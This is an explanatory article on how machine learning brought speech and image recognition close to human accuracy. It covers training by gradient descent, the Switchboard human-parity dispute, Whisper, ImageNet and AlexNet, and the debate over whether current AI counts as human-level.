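# Speech and image recognition by machine learning, and what AI still needed to pass tests and write fluently

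## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Speech recognition converts spoken words into text, and image recognition names what a picture shows. Between about 2010 and 2017, computers came close to human accuracy at both through machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Yet the same kind of program could not read a textbook chapter and answer questions on it, or write a good page. In a February 2023 interview with Alex Konrad of Forbes, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked how many more inventions it would take before AI was intelligent "in the sense of passing tests and being able to write fluently".

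By the time of the interview, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Gates was already ranking AI with the personal computer and the internet, as Mollman reported in *Bill Gates says A.I. like ChatGPT is ‘every bit as important’* (2023). Six years earlier he had been much less sure of the technology. On 27 February 2017 he took questions from the public on Reddit, in a session that SiliconANGLE covered in *Bill Gates on Steve Jobs, the woes of the world* (2017). One user asked which advance he most wanted to see in his lifetime. The World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* gives his full answer, which was that computers should "read and understand information like humans do". He wrote that they did not yet know how to represent knowledge, and so could not "read a text book and pass a test". Representing knowledge means holding facts in a form that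 a program can combine and use to answer questions nobody prepared it for. Gates repeated the complaint in April 2018, when he told students at Harvard that computers could not read a book and pass an AP test (Advanced Placement exams are college-level papers for American school pupils). Harvard SEAS (2018), the university's engineering school, quotes him as saying he was jealous that the students would get to work on the problem.

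As of December 2026, AI systems pass tests and write fluently. Bill Gates had challenged OpenAI to build a system that could pass the AP Biology exam, and OpenAI did so within months. In August 2026 he told the technology site GeekWire that he "did not expect that a statistical machine would essentially learn to read". People now dispute what else human-level intelligence requires.

### Networks, weights and training

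A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. A common rule turns any negative total into zero. The result goes to units in the next layer, where a weight sets how much it counts in each unit's sum. If the input is a photograph, the numbers entering the first layer are the brightness values of its pixels, and the numbers leaving the last layer are scores, one for each name the network can give. Large networks today have hundreds of billions of these adjustable weights, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

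The idea goes back to the late 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a program that adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. By the early 1970s, most of the field had turned to hand-written rules. Transformer describes a project from that decade in which researchers asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program could not include anything the doctors were unable to put into words. This is a serious problem for recognition, because hardly anyone can explain how they tell a spoken "b" from a "p", or a wolf from a husky.

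Training avoids this difficulty because it requires only examples and a way to measure error. The weights start as random numbers. The program makes a prediction and compares it with the right answer. For each weight, it then computes the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the collection of all the slopes.

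One weight is enough to show it. Suppose a program is to learn the price of apples from till receipts. It multiplies the number of kilos by its weight *w* and offers the product as the price. A receipt shows 2 kilos for 6 euros, so the right weight is 3, but the program happens to start at 1 and predicts 2 euros. Take the error to be the square of the difference between prediction and truth:

error = (2*w* − 6)² = (2 − 6)² = 16

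The slope of this error is 2 × (2*w* − 6) × 2, which is −16 when *w* is 1. Because the slope is negative, raising the weight would lower the error. The program multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight: 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. It then repeats these steps with the new weight.

| Corrections made | Weight | Predicted price (euros) | Squared error |
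|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 5.98 | 0.00 |

The corrections shrink automatically as the slope flattens near the right value, but they also have to start small. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first correction would move the weight from 1 to 5.8, raising the prediction to 11.60 euros and nearly doubling the error to 31.36. A real network adjusts all its weights together in the same way, usually based on the average error over a batch of examples, and repeats this a great many times.

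After training, developers normally leave the weights unchanged, so the network does not go on learning on the job as people do. Everything it has learned is in those numbers, and telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not alter them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

The apple program had a receipt with the right price on it. Supervised learning is training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, and it is how the recognition systems of the 2010s mostly learned. For speech, an example is a recording with a transcript that somebody typed; for images, it is a photograph with the name of the thing in it. People have to supply all those answers, which makes the method expensive. It also suits some skills better than others. A photograph of a dog has a short correct label, but "write a good page about the French Revolution" has no single right answer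 to compare with.

If a customer now brings 5 kilos to the till, the program predicts about 15 euros, although no receipt in its training showed 5 kilos. Getting the right answer on examples that were not in the training data is called generalisation, and it is the purpose of training. A program that only stored its receipts would make no errors on them but could not predict the price of a new quantity. Large networks have enough weights that they can come close to memorising their training examples and then fail on new ones. Developers guard against this by keeping some examples out of training and measuring the error on those. However, these examples generally come from the same source as the rest, so the check can miss errors the program would make elsewhere, such as at a shop across town that charges 4 euros a kilo.

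### Benchmarks and human parity

To compare systems, researchers need to test them all on the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The items may be recorded telephone calls, labelled photographs or exam questions, and the result is typically a single percentage.

That percentage depends heavily on which items were included. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested several current language models, the networks behind chatbots, on exams in electrical and computer engineering. Every model did markedly worse on questions that required it to read a figure, such as a circuit diagram. The electrical engineering exams had 2.6 times the proportion of such questions, so the overall scores made the models look weak at electrical engineering. On text-only questions, the gap between the subjects nearly disappeared, and the strongest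 models were accurate at this doctoral level. Two other findings affect how far a score can be trusted. Answers to individual questions changed with the language of the question, and nearly half of the items were answered correctly in every run, so those items could not distinguish better models from worse ones.

Human parity is a score equal to that of a particular group of people on a particular benchmark. Suppose hired transcribers get 6 words in 100 wrong on a set of recorded calls. A machine with the same error rate has reached parity with those transcribers on those calls. It might do far worse than they would in a noisy street, and a listener who grew up with the callers' dialect might beat both. Newspapers tend to shorten such a result to "as good as humans". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to this shorthand, arguing that people differ so much in culture, education and access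 to tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. This is a good objection to loose talk of human level. It is much weaker against a parity claim that specifies the people and test items, though such a claim is also much more modest.

### Recognition, test-passing and human-level intelligence

A recognition system takes an input and gives a type of answer that was fixed in advance. A speech recogniser's task is always to identify the words spoken, and an image recogniser chooses from a list of names that its makers drew up. Both can do this well with very little understanding of what the words or objects are for, which limited smart speakers in 2017. By then, Microsoft had built software that transcribed natural conversation better than a human stenographer, according to the World Economic Forum article, but working out what a speaker wanted, and doing it, was much harder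 for a machine.

An exam asks different questions each time. To explain why a plant cell swells in fresh water, a candidate has to understand the question, recall facts about membranes and salt that it does not contain, combine them and express the result. This is why Gates chose an exam as his milestone. But an exam is a benchmark designed for people. When a student does well in biology, the examiner can safely assume other abilities, such as holding a conversation or coping with next year's course, because in people these abilities usually occur together. For a machine, each of those assumptions needs its own evidence. The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in 2019, summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that benchmarks measure skill and that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason.

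Human-level intelligence is the ability to learn and do the whole range of mental tasks that people do, as well as they do them. The field usually calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though the term's meaning varies by author. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to measure them with the tests that psychologists use on people. By that measure, the systems of 2025 were narrower than educated people but far better at some tasks. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser separates how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them, which the term tends to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this scheme, the recognition systems of 2017 belong near the calculator, because parity with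 human transcribers was evidence of high skill but almost no evidence of breadth.

People disagree about whether today's models have both. OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was close when it released its model Astra in September 2026. Earlier that year, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models already qualify. As Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego explains their argument, we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, and we should treat machines the same way. They rank the evidence in tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in a 2025 experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving, which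 Chen and colleagues also count as achieved. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because few people reach it.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this mistakes success on well-known tasks for the ability to handle new ones flexibly, which is what the term originally meant. The philosopher Tim Maudlin went further in a discussion on Daily Nous, the philosophy blog that published *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could produce all the right outputs, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin therefore argues that how a system arrives at its answers must also count as evidence. The example shows that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence, but not that any actual network works like a table.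 If a network generalises to questions for which no answer was stored, that is some evidence that it works differently.

Daniel Story, another contributor to that discussion, raised a stronger objection. Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for bodily skill as a bias in favour of humans, but their own starting point, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", already makes humans the standard. A definition in terms of mental tasks avoids this difficulty by leaving bodily skill aside, but another remains. The definition above includes learning tasks as well as doing them, and even a high score on a set of tasks mainly measures the doing. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called the current models AGI had he seen them seven years earlier, but that they still lacked the ability to learn from experience,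 as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

Researchers have given three main answers to the question of what the recognition systems lacked. The first is that prediction at large scale is enough, because a network that learns to predict text with sufficient data and computing power also acquires knowledge and the ability to reason. The second is that reasoning needs its own mechanism, a view Gates leaned towards when he thought explicit logic would be necessary. The third is that machines need new ways to learn, from the results of their own actions and from far fewer examples, before they can match people.

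## How deep learning learned to transcribe speech

Around 2010, deep networks replaced one part of a speech recognition design that engineers had been refining for decades. Microsoft's 2016 system, which the company described as reaching human parity, still used most of the other parts.

### The older design

The software first cuts a recording into frames, overlapping slices about 25 milliseconds long that start every 10 milliseconds. It reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers that describe how strong the sound is at different pitches. A second of speech becomes about 100 frames, and the software must then find the words most likely to have produced them.

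Write W for a candidate sequence of words. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of W given the sound is p(sound given W) × P(W), divided by the probability of the sound itself. The sound is the same whichever words the system is considering, so the divisor cannot affect the choice. That leaves this rule:

chosen words = the W with the highest p(sound given W) × P(W)

Suppose a caller orders "a pint of milk", but a hiss on the line makes the last word fit "silk" twice as well as "milk". If people say "a pint of milk" 1,000 times as often as "a pint of silk", the product of fit and frequency still favours "milk" by 500 to 1.

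P(W) comes from a language model, which older systems built mostly by counting how often word sequences appeared in text. Since most long sentences have never occurred before, the model estimates the probability of each word from only the previous two or three and multiplies these probabilities. The networks behind chatbots are also called language models because they predict the next piece of text, though from far more of what came before.

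The other factor, p(sound given W), needs a model of how words turn into sound over time, and this was the job of the hidden Markov model. A pronunciation dictionary spells each word as a string of speech sounds, so that "cat" has three. Each speech sound becomes a chain of states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves on to the next, with a fixed probability for each. Staying put for several frames lets the same chain fit a slow speaker as well as a fast one. The states are hidden because the recording contains only the sound. For any one path through the states:

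p(sound and path given W) = the product, over all frames, of P(state given previous state) × p(frame given state)

Adding this up over every possible path gives p(sound given W). A recogniser usually looks for the single best path instead, which the Viterbi algorithm can find without trying every path.

Neighbouring sounds also change one another. In "soon", the lips round for the "oo" during the "s", so the "s" sounds different from the one in "seen". Engineers therefore gave each speech sound a separate version for every pair of neighbours, then merged the versions that sounded alike, which typically left several thousand states.

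The remaining quantity, p(frame given state), is the probability that a given state would produce a given frame. Speech recognisers estimated it with Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian is a bell curve, or in many dimensions a cloud of points that thins out away from its centre. One cloud cannot cover all the ways people begin a "b", so each state had a mixture of Gaussians, often dozens.

Gaussian mixtures are easy to fit and were very hard to beat, but they describe speech inefficiently. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a sphere. A centre and a radius describe every point on its surface, but covering that surface with Gaussians takes a great many of them. Speech is similar because a fairly small number of movements in the mouth and throat produce all of its variety. Mixtures also gain little from using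 several neighbouring frames at once, because those frames are strongly correlated and the kind of Gaussian that needs less computation assumes uncorrelated inputs.

### A network in place of the Gaussians

Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM describe how a deep network took over the scoring of frames. Training it required the correct state for every frame, and nobody could label millions of frames by hand, so the old system labelled them. Given a recording and its transcript, it found the most probable state for each frame, and the network then learned by gradient descent to predict those labels. The network's input was typically a frame and the five on either side, and its output was a probability for each of the thousands of states.

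This is the wrong way round for the hidden Markov model, which needs the probability of the frame given the state. Bayes's theorem converts one into the other:

p(frame given state) = P(state given frame) × p(frame) / P(state)

The term p(frame) is the same for every state, so the system can ignore it and only has to divide each of the network's outputs by that state's share of the training frames. Suppose silence makes up 30% of all frames and the start of a "b" only 0.1%. For one quiet frame, the network gives silence a probability of 60% and the "b" 2%. Division gives 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for silence and 0.02 / 0.001 = 20 for the "b", so the frame fits the "b" ten times better. Without the division, the system would favor silence twice for being common, because the rest of the model already takes that into account.

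Everything else stayed as it was, including the dictionary, the hidden Markov model and the word model.

Networks with many layers were difficult to train from random weights. To address this, the Toronto group first trained the layers one at a time on unlabelled sound, so that each learned to model the output of the layer below, and then trained the whole network on the labels. This method helped revive interest in neural networks for speech, but it turned out to matter less than it had seemed. It improved results on a large set of telephone calls by less than one percentage point, and Hinton and colleagues concluded that well-chosen random starting weights could save much of the training time that the method saved.

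### Word error rate and the first results

The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine writes "the cat sat on a mat today", it has substituted "a" for "the" and inserted "today". That is two errors for six spoken words, an error rate of 33%. Inserted words count as errors but do not add to the number of words spoken, so a very bad transcript can have an error rate above 100%.

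A result on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls from the 1990s in which pairs of strangers discuss a set topic, convinced many researchers. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) cut the word error rate on one set of test calls by a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton and colleagues break down the gain. All the systems below learned from the same 309 hours of calls.

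| Method of scoring frames | Weights (millions) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 | 29.4 |
| The same, with ten neighbouring frames as extra input | 45.1 | 25.7 |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 | 19.6 |
| The same, with better frame labels and most weights removed | 15.2 | 18.5 |

With one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) and no neighbouring frames, the network did worse than the Gaussian mixtures, which helps explain why earlier attempts had not replaced them. The largest improvement came from arranging the same number of weights in seven layers. A Gaussian system needed about 2,000 hours of training calls and several passes over each recording to match the final result.

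Results elsewhere were more uneven. On English broadcast news, the deep network lowered the error rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%. On Google's voice input for phones, the rate fell from 16.0% to 12.3%, even though the older system had trained on far more data. On YouTube videos it fell from 52.3% to 47.6%, so the deep network still made nearly one error for every two words.

### The dispute over human parity

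In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard. The system, described by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, combined the outputs of several networks, some of them convolutional and residual designs borrowed from image recognition. The researchers also added neural networks to the count-based word model. With one of the sound networks, this lowered the error rate by nearly a quarter, from 8.6% to 6.6%, without any change to the analysis of the sound.

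To claim that its system matched human transcribers, Microsoft needed a human error rate to compare it with, and the usual figure of 4% turned out to come from a "personal communication" with no supporting data. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, where one person typed a transcript and another corrected it. The researchers added the test calls to a weekly batch without comment. The calls came from two sets, Switchboard and CallHome. In the CallHome recordings, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

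IBM researchers thought the resulting human error rates looked high and ran their own experiment. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers with good records work independently, listening to each passage three or four times. A senior colleague then checked their work.

| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
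|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Saon and colleagues concluded that nobody had reached human parity on Switchboard yet and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream". Their Switchboard conclusion is weak because IBM picked its best transcriber by looking at scores on the test itself, and another of its three transcribers had an error rate of 5.6%, slightly worse than IBM's machine. Microsoft's margin was no more reliable, since a tenth of a percentage point is about 20 words in a test of 21,000. The gap on CallHome is too wide for the choice of transcriber to explain, because all three of IBM's transcribers had error rates below 8%.

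IBM's transcribers left out far fewer words than Microsoft's had. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) suggest that this was partly because IBM's transcribers could hear the entire conversation, while Microsoft's heard isolated snippets, as the machine did. Stolcke and Droppo, who had worked on the Microsoft system, also point out that adding transcribers or letting them confer could always improve the human score further. Microsoft had shown parity with ordinary commercial transcription under the same conditions as the machine, but people who had time and context were still much better at following conversations between relatives.

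Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked whether this had helped their machine. It made more errors on the four new speakers than on the others, 7.5% against 5.9%. But human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same difference, 7.7% against 6.0%, so those four were probably just harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to be sure.

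The same study also compared the mistakes made by human transcribers and the machine. Both tended to struggle with the same speakers, and both mostly dropped or confused short words such as "I", "it" and "and". The main exception was that the machine often wrote "uh-huh" when the speaker had said "uh". Speakers use "uh" to keep their turn, while listeners use "uh-huh" to encourage the other person to go on. The human transcribers rarely mixed them up. At a conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, one human and one automatic, next to the correct text. The visitors picked out the human one in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not reliably better than guessing.

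Some of the remaining errors counted against speech recognition systems were mistakes in the official transcripts. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a linguist correct these transcripts, in which a script had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am" whatever the speaker had said. With the corrected transcripts and more lenient rules for sounds such as "uh-huh", the error rate of a newer IBM research system fell from a published 4.3% to 2.3%. The best two of four paid human services scored 4.3% and 4.8%, so on this benchmark machines had overtaken the human transcription that customers could buy. The linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but none of the machines', so any bias from this probably favoured the people. But the IBM system had been trained on speech from most of the speakers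 in the test, and the paid services were not the transcribers IBM had hand-picked in 2017.

### From sound straight to text

The parity systems still depended on a dictionary, hidden Markov states and frame labels from an earlier recogniser. A simpler approach is to train one network on recordings and their transcripts to learn the whole mapping. This is difficult because a transcript gives the letters in order but does not show which of several hundred frames each letter belongs to.

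Connectionist temporal classification, which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids this problem by considering every possible timing at once. At each frame the network gives a probability to each letter and to an extra symbol, the blank, which means "no new letter here". To produce text, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "aat" and "a-t" both become "at". A double letter needs a blank between its two letters, because "ll" would otherwise merge into "l".

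Take the word "at" spread over three frames, and suppose the network gives these probabilities:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five paths produce "at". Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.126 for "aat", 0.126 for "att", 0.168 for "a-t", 0.063 for "-at" and 0.036 for "at-". Their sum, 0.519, is the probability of the text "at". Training adjusts the weights to raise this total for the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark when each letter occurs. Real recordings have far too many paths to list, but the sum can be computed frame by frame.

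With this method, the network processes the sound and then scores each frame's symbol without regard to the symbols chosen for other frames, so it has no direct way to prefer a likely spelling or phrase. A common alternative splits the network into an encoder, which turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The decoder chooses each token based on both the sound and the text so far, so in effect it contains its own word model. Most current decoders use the transformer, a network design explained in a later section.

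OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is a system of this type, and its main novelty was the training data. The Switchboard systems had about 2,000 hours of transcribed calls, whereas OpenAI collected hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings from the internet, with whatever transcripts came with them. Such data is called weakly labelled because the transcripts are often rough or incomplete, but it covers many languages, voices, microphones and subjects, and Whisper could transcribe new kinds of recording without retraining for each one. About a third of the open models compared in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) take their encoder or design from Whisper.

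### Accuracy in 2026

The Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard is a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In March 2026 it covered 86 systems. The best averaged a 5.42% word error rate on short English recordings, which included meetings, company earnings calls and audiobooks. Whisper's largest version averaged 7.44%. Six of the top ten used a language model pretrained on large amounts of text as their decoder. Systems with connectionist temporal classification were less accurate but very fast. One processed speech at 6,400 times the speed of the recording with an 8.96% error rate, compared with 525 times for the most accurate system. Long recordings were harder for all the systems, and the lowest average error rate on them was 7.32%.

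These figures are barely lower than Microsoft's 5.8% from 2016, but the tests are different. Microsoft had tuned its system to one kind of telephone call, while the leaderboard averages over many kinds of recording. On another benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Whisper's error rate is only 4.2%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.9% on the same benchmark without special training for transcription. By September 2026, the Chinese company StepFun had the lowest rate, 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026).

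Coverage of languages has grown even faster than accuracy. One system from Meta handles 1,676 languages, and Srivastav and colleagues measured its average error rate at 4.39% in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The recordings were of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation, and these five languages have plenty of training data, so the figure is poor evidence of the system's accuracy in the other 1,671. Adding languages can also reduce accuracy. When NVIDIA extended one of its English models to 25 languages, the model's English error rate rose from 6.05% to 6.32%.

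### The failures that remain

Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird warn in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that developers can tune a model to a public test, which may raise its scores without improving the underlying skill. In May 2026 the organisers of the Open ASR Leaderboard added recordings that they keep private. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes scripted American speech as often saturated, meaning that good systems are hard to tell apart by their scores. The private recordings therefore include spontaneous conversation and Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents. The organisers added Egyptian and Nigerian English in November (Bezzam, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). A speaker whose accent is rare in the training data may get a much worse transcript than the average score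 suggests.

Overlapping voices pose a more basic problem, because many recognisers produce a single stream of text and have no place for the words of a second person talking at the same time. People sharing one line can cause errors even when they take turns. Microsoft's parity system assumed one speaker at each end of a call, and in the two CallHome conversations where somebody else joined in, Stolcke and Droppo found error rates of 37.5% and 64.7% for the extra speaker. Distance from the microphone adds echo and background noise. In June 2026, the acoustic simulation company Treble Technologies (2026) and Hugging Face launched a public test of these conditions, including competing speech.

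Systems with a decoder can also invent text. The decoder predicts each token from the sound and the words already written. Silence provides almost no information, so the decoder may then produce text that was common in its training data. Internet subtitles often contain lines that nobody speaks, such as a credit to the subtitler, and Whisper is known for producing such lines during silence. An invented sentence can be fluent and fit the context, so a reader without the recording is unlikely to notice it.

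Word error rate also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters, since a wrong "the" counts the same as a wrong digit in an account number. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, December 2026) reported results on 300 workplace recordings full of phone numbers, file paths and commands. Whisper and a model from NVIDIA both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87% of the exact values and the NVIDIA model 79%.

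## How deep learning learned to name what is in a picture

Deep networks entered speech recognition by replacing one component of an older design, but in image recognition they replaced nearly the whole design. Most of the image recognition field switched to them within a year of a contest result in 2012.

### Features designed by hand

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with separate brightness values for red, green and blue. Comparing these values directly is a poor way to recognise objects, because nearly every value changes if the photographer takes a step to the left. Before 2012, engineers wrote programs that turned the pixels into features, numbers meant to stay similar when only the lighting or the viewpoint changed.

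SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, was a popular feature. It divides a small patch of the picture into 16 cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within every cell, which gives 128 numbers. A photograph contains thousands of patches, so the software had to summarise them, most simply by sorting them into a few thousand typical kinds and counting the patches of each kind. For each category, such as "dog" or "sofa", a classifier multiplied each count by a weight and added up the products to get a score.

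Training on labelled examples set only the weights in that last step, the classifier. If the features left out useful information, such as how the patches were arranged, training could not recover it.

### ImageNet and its contest

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009 as an attempt to collect pictures for most English nouns. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges groups of synonyms in a hierarchy, with "whippet" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team found pictures by entering each noun into several image search engines. To get more variety, they added words from higher in the hierarchy ("whippet dog") and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. By August 2014 the collection had 14,197,122 images under 21,841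 entries.

Search engines return many wrong pictures, so people had to check them. The team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay. Workers read a definition and marked which pictures in a set contained the object. Several people voted on each picture, and the number of votes depended on the noun, because people agree more easily about "cat" than about "Burmese cat". When Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images, they found five wrong labels.

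The contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the classes. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled training images, and from 2011 the organisers scored the entries on 100,000 test images whose labels they kept secret. From 2012 the 1,000 classes included 120 breeds of dog.

Each image had only one official label, even if it showed several things. If a golden retriever is lying on a studio couch and the label is "studio couch", a system that answers "golden retriever" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of images whose official label is not among the five guesses, and top-1 error is the share whose official label is not the system's best guess.

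### Convolution, pooling and layers

The networks that won from 2012 on learn their own features through convolution. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The filter below has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The picture is dark (1) except for a bright area (9) at the lower right.

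| Picture | Filter | Result | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 | −1 0 1 | 0 0 8 8 | 0 16 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 | −1 0 1 | 0 0 16 16 | 0 24 |
| 1 1 1 1 9 9 | −1 0 1 | 0 0 24 24 | |
| 1 1 1 1 9 9 | | 0 0 24 24 | |
| 1 1 1 1 9 9 | | | |
| 1 1 1 1 9 9 | | | |

In the top left corner, all nine pixels are 1. The filter's left column contributes −3 and its right column 3, so the result is 0. In the bottom right corner, the left column covers three dark pixels and the right column three bright ones, which gives −3 + 27 = 24. The filter therefore gives large numbers where the picture brightens from left to right, and zero where the brightness is even.

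Pooling then shrinks the result, here by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. If the left edge of the bright area moved one pixel to the right, the result would change but the pooled numbers would stay the same. Moving the edge one pixel to the left would change them, so pooling only partly protects against small shifts.

In a real network, gradient descent sets the filter's weights. Because the same filter is applied across the entire picture, a network that learns to detect an edge in one place can detect it anywhere. Reusing the filter also requires far fewer weights. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, had 96 filters with 363 weights each, for a total of about 35,000. A single ordinary unit connected to every value in the same picture would need 150,528 weights.

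The next layer applies its filters to the results of the first. One filter might respond to a corner, where a vertical edge meets a horizontal edge. These filters also cover more of the picture. In the example, each pooled number summarises a square of four by four pixels, so a three-by-three filter applied to the pooled numbers covers eight by eight pixels. After several layers, a unit can respond to an arrangement of edges and textures, such as an eye or a wheel, and units in later layers can respond to combinations of these parts.

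AlexNet's creators found both ends of this progression in their network. The first-layer filters had learned to detect blobs of colour and edges at various angles. In the last hidden layer, photographs of elephants in different poses produced similar numbers, though their pixels had little in common. The division into edges, parts and objects is approximate, because training only lowers the final error and does not assign a role to any layer.

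### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 contest. It had five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, with 60 million weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a top-5 error of 15.3% for their entry, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

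The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. Five networks trained only on the contest's images reached 16.4%, and a single network reached 18.2%. Even the single network beat the runner-up by eight percentage points, so extra data and averaging account for only a small part of the lead.

Yann LeCun and colleagues had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits around 1990. Krizhevsky and colleagues could train a much larger one because they had ImageNet's labelled pictures and fast graphics processors. These chips, built for video games, can do the many simple calculations in a convolution at the same time. Training took five to six days on two of them. Each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network between them. The split network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points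 lower than that of a network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, trained on one processor.

Rectified linear units, which turn negative totals into zero and leave positive ones alone, made training faster. Many earlier networks used a curve called tanh, which flattens out for large totals. At a total of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, while the slope of a rectified linear unit is 1. Networks trained by gradient descent learn very slowly where the curve is flat. In a test on a smaller set of pictures, a network with rectified linear units reached the same training error six times faster than one with tanh.

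The network could easily memorise its training pictures, because it had 60 million weights and the 1.2 million labels supplied only about 12 million bits of information to set them (about 10 bits for each choice among 1,000 labels). Dropout reduced this memorisation. During training, it sets each unit's output to zero with a probability of one half, choosing afresh for every picture. Each unit therefore has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of other units. Krizhevsky and colleagues used dropout in two of the last three layers and found that the network memorised substantially without it, though using dropout doubled the number of training steps. They also trained on random crops and mirror images of each picture. Without these, memorisation would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

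### Residual networks

After AlexNet, entrants added more layers. The best networks of 2014 had about 20, and simply adding more made them worse. One reason was the vanishing gradient. The slope of the error for a weight in an early layer is a product of factors from all the layers above it. If each factor is about 0.5, the slope shrinks to about a billionth of its size after 30 layers, and the early layers hardly learn. By 2015, researchers had largely solved this by choosing the starting weights carefully and rescaling the numbers between layers.

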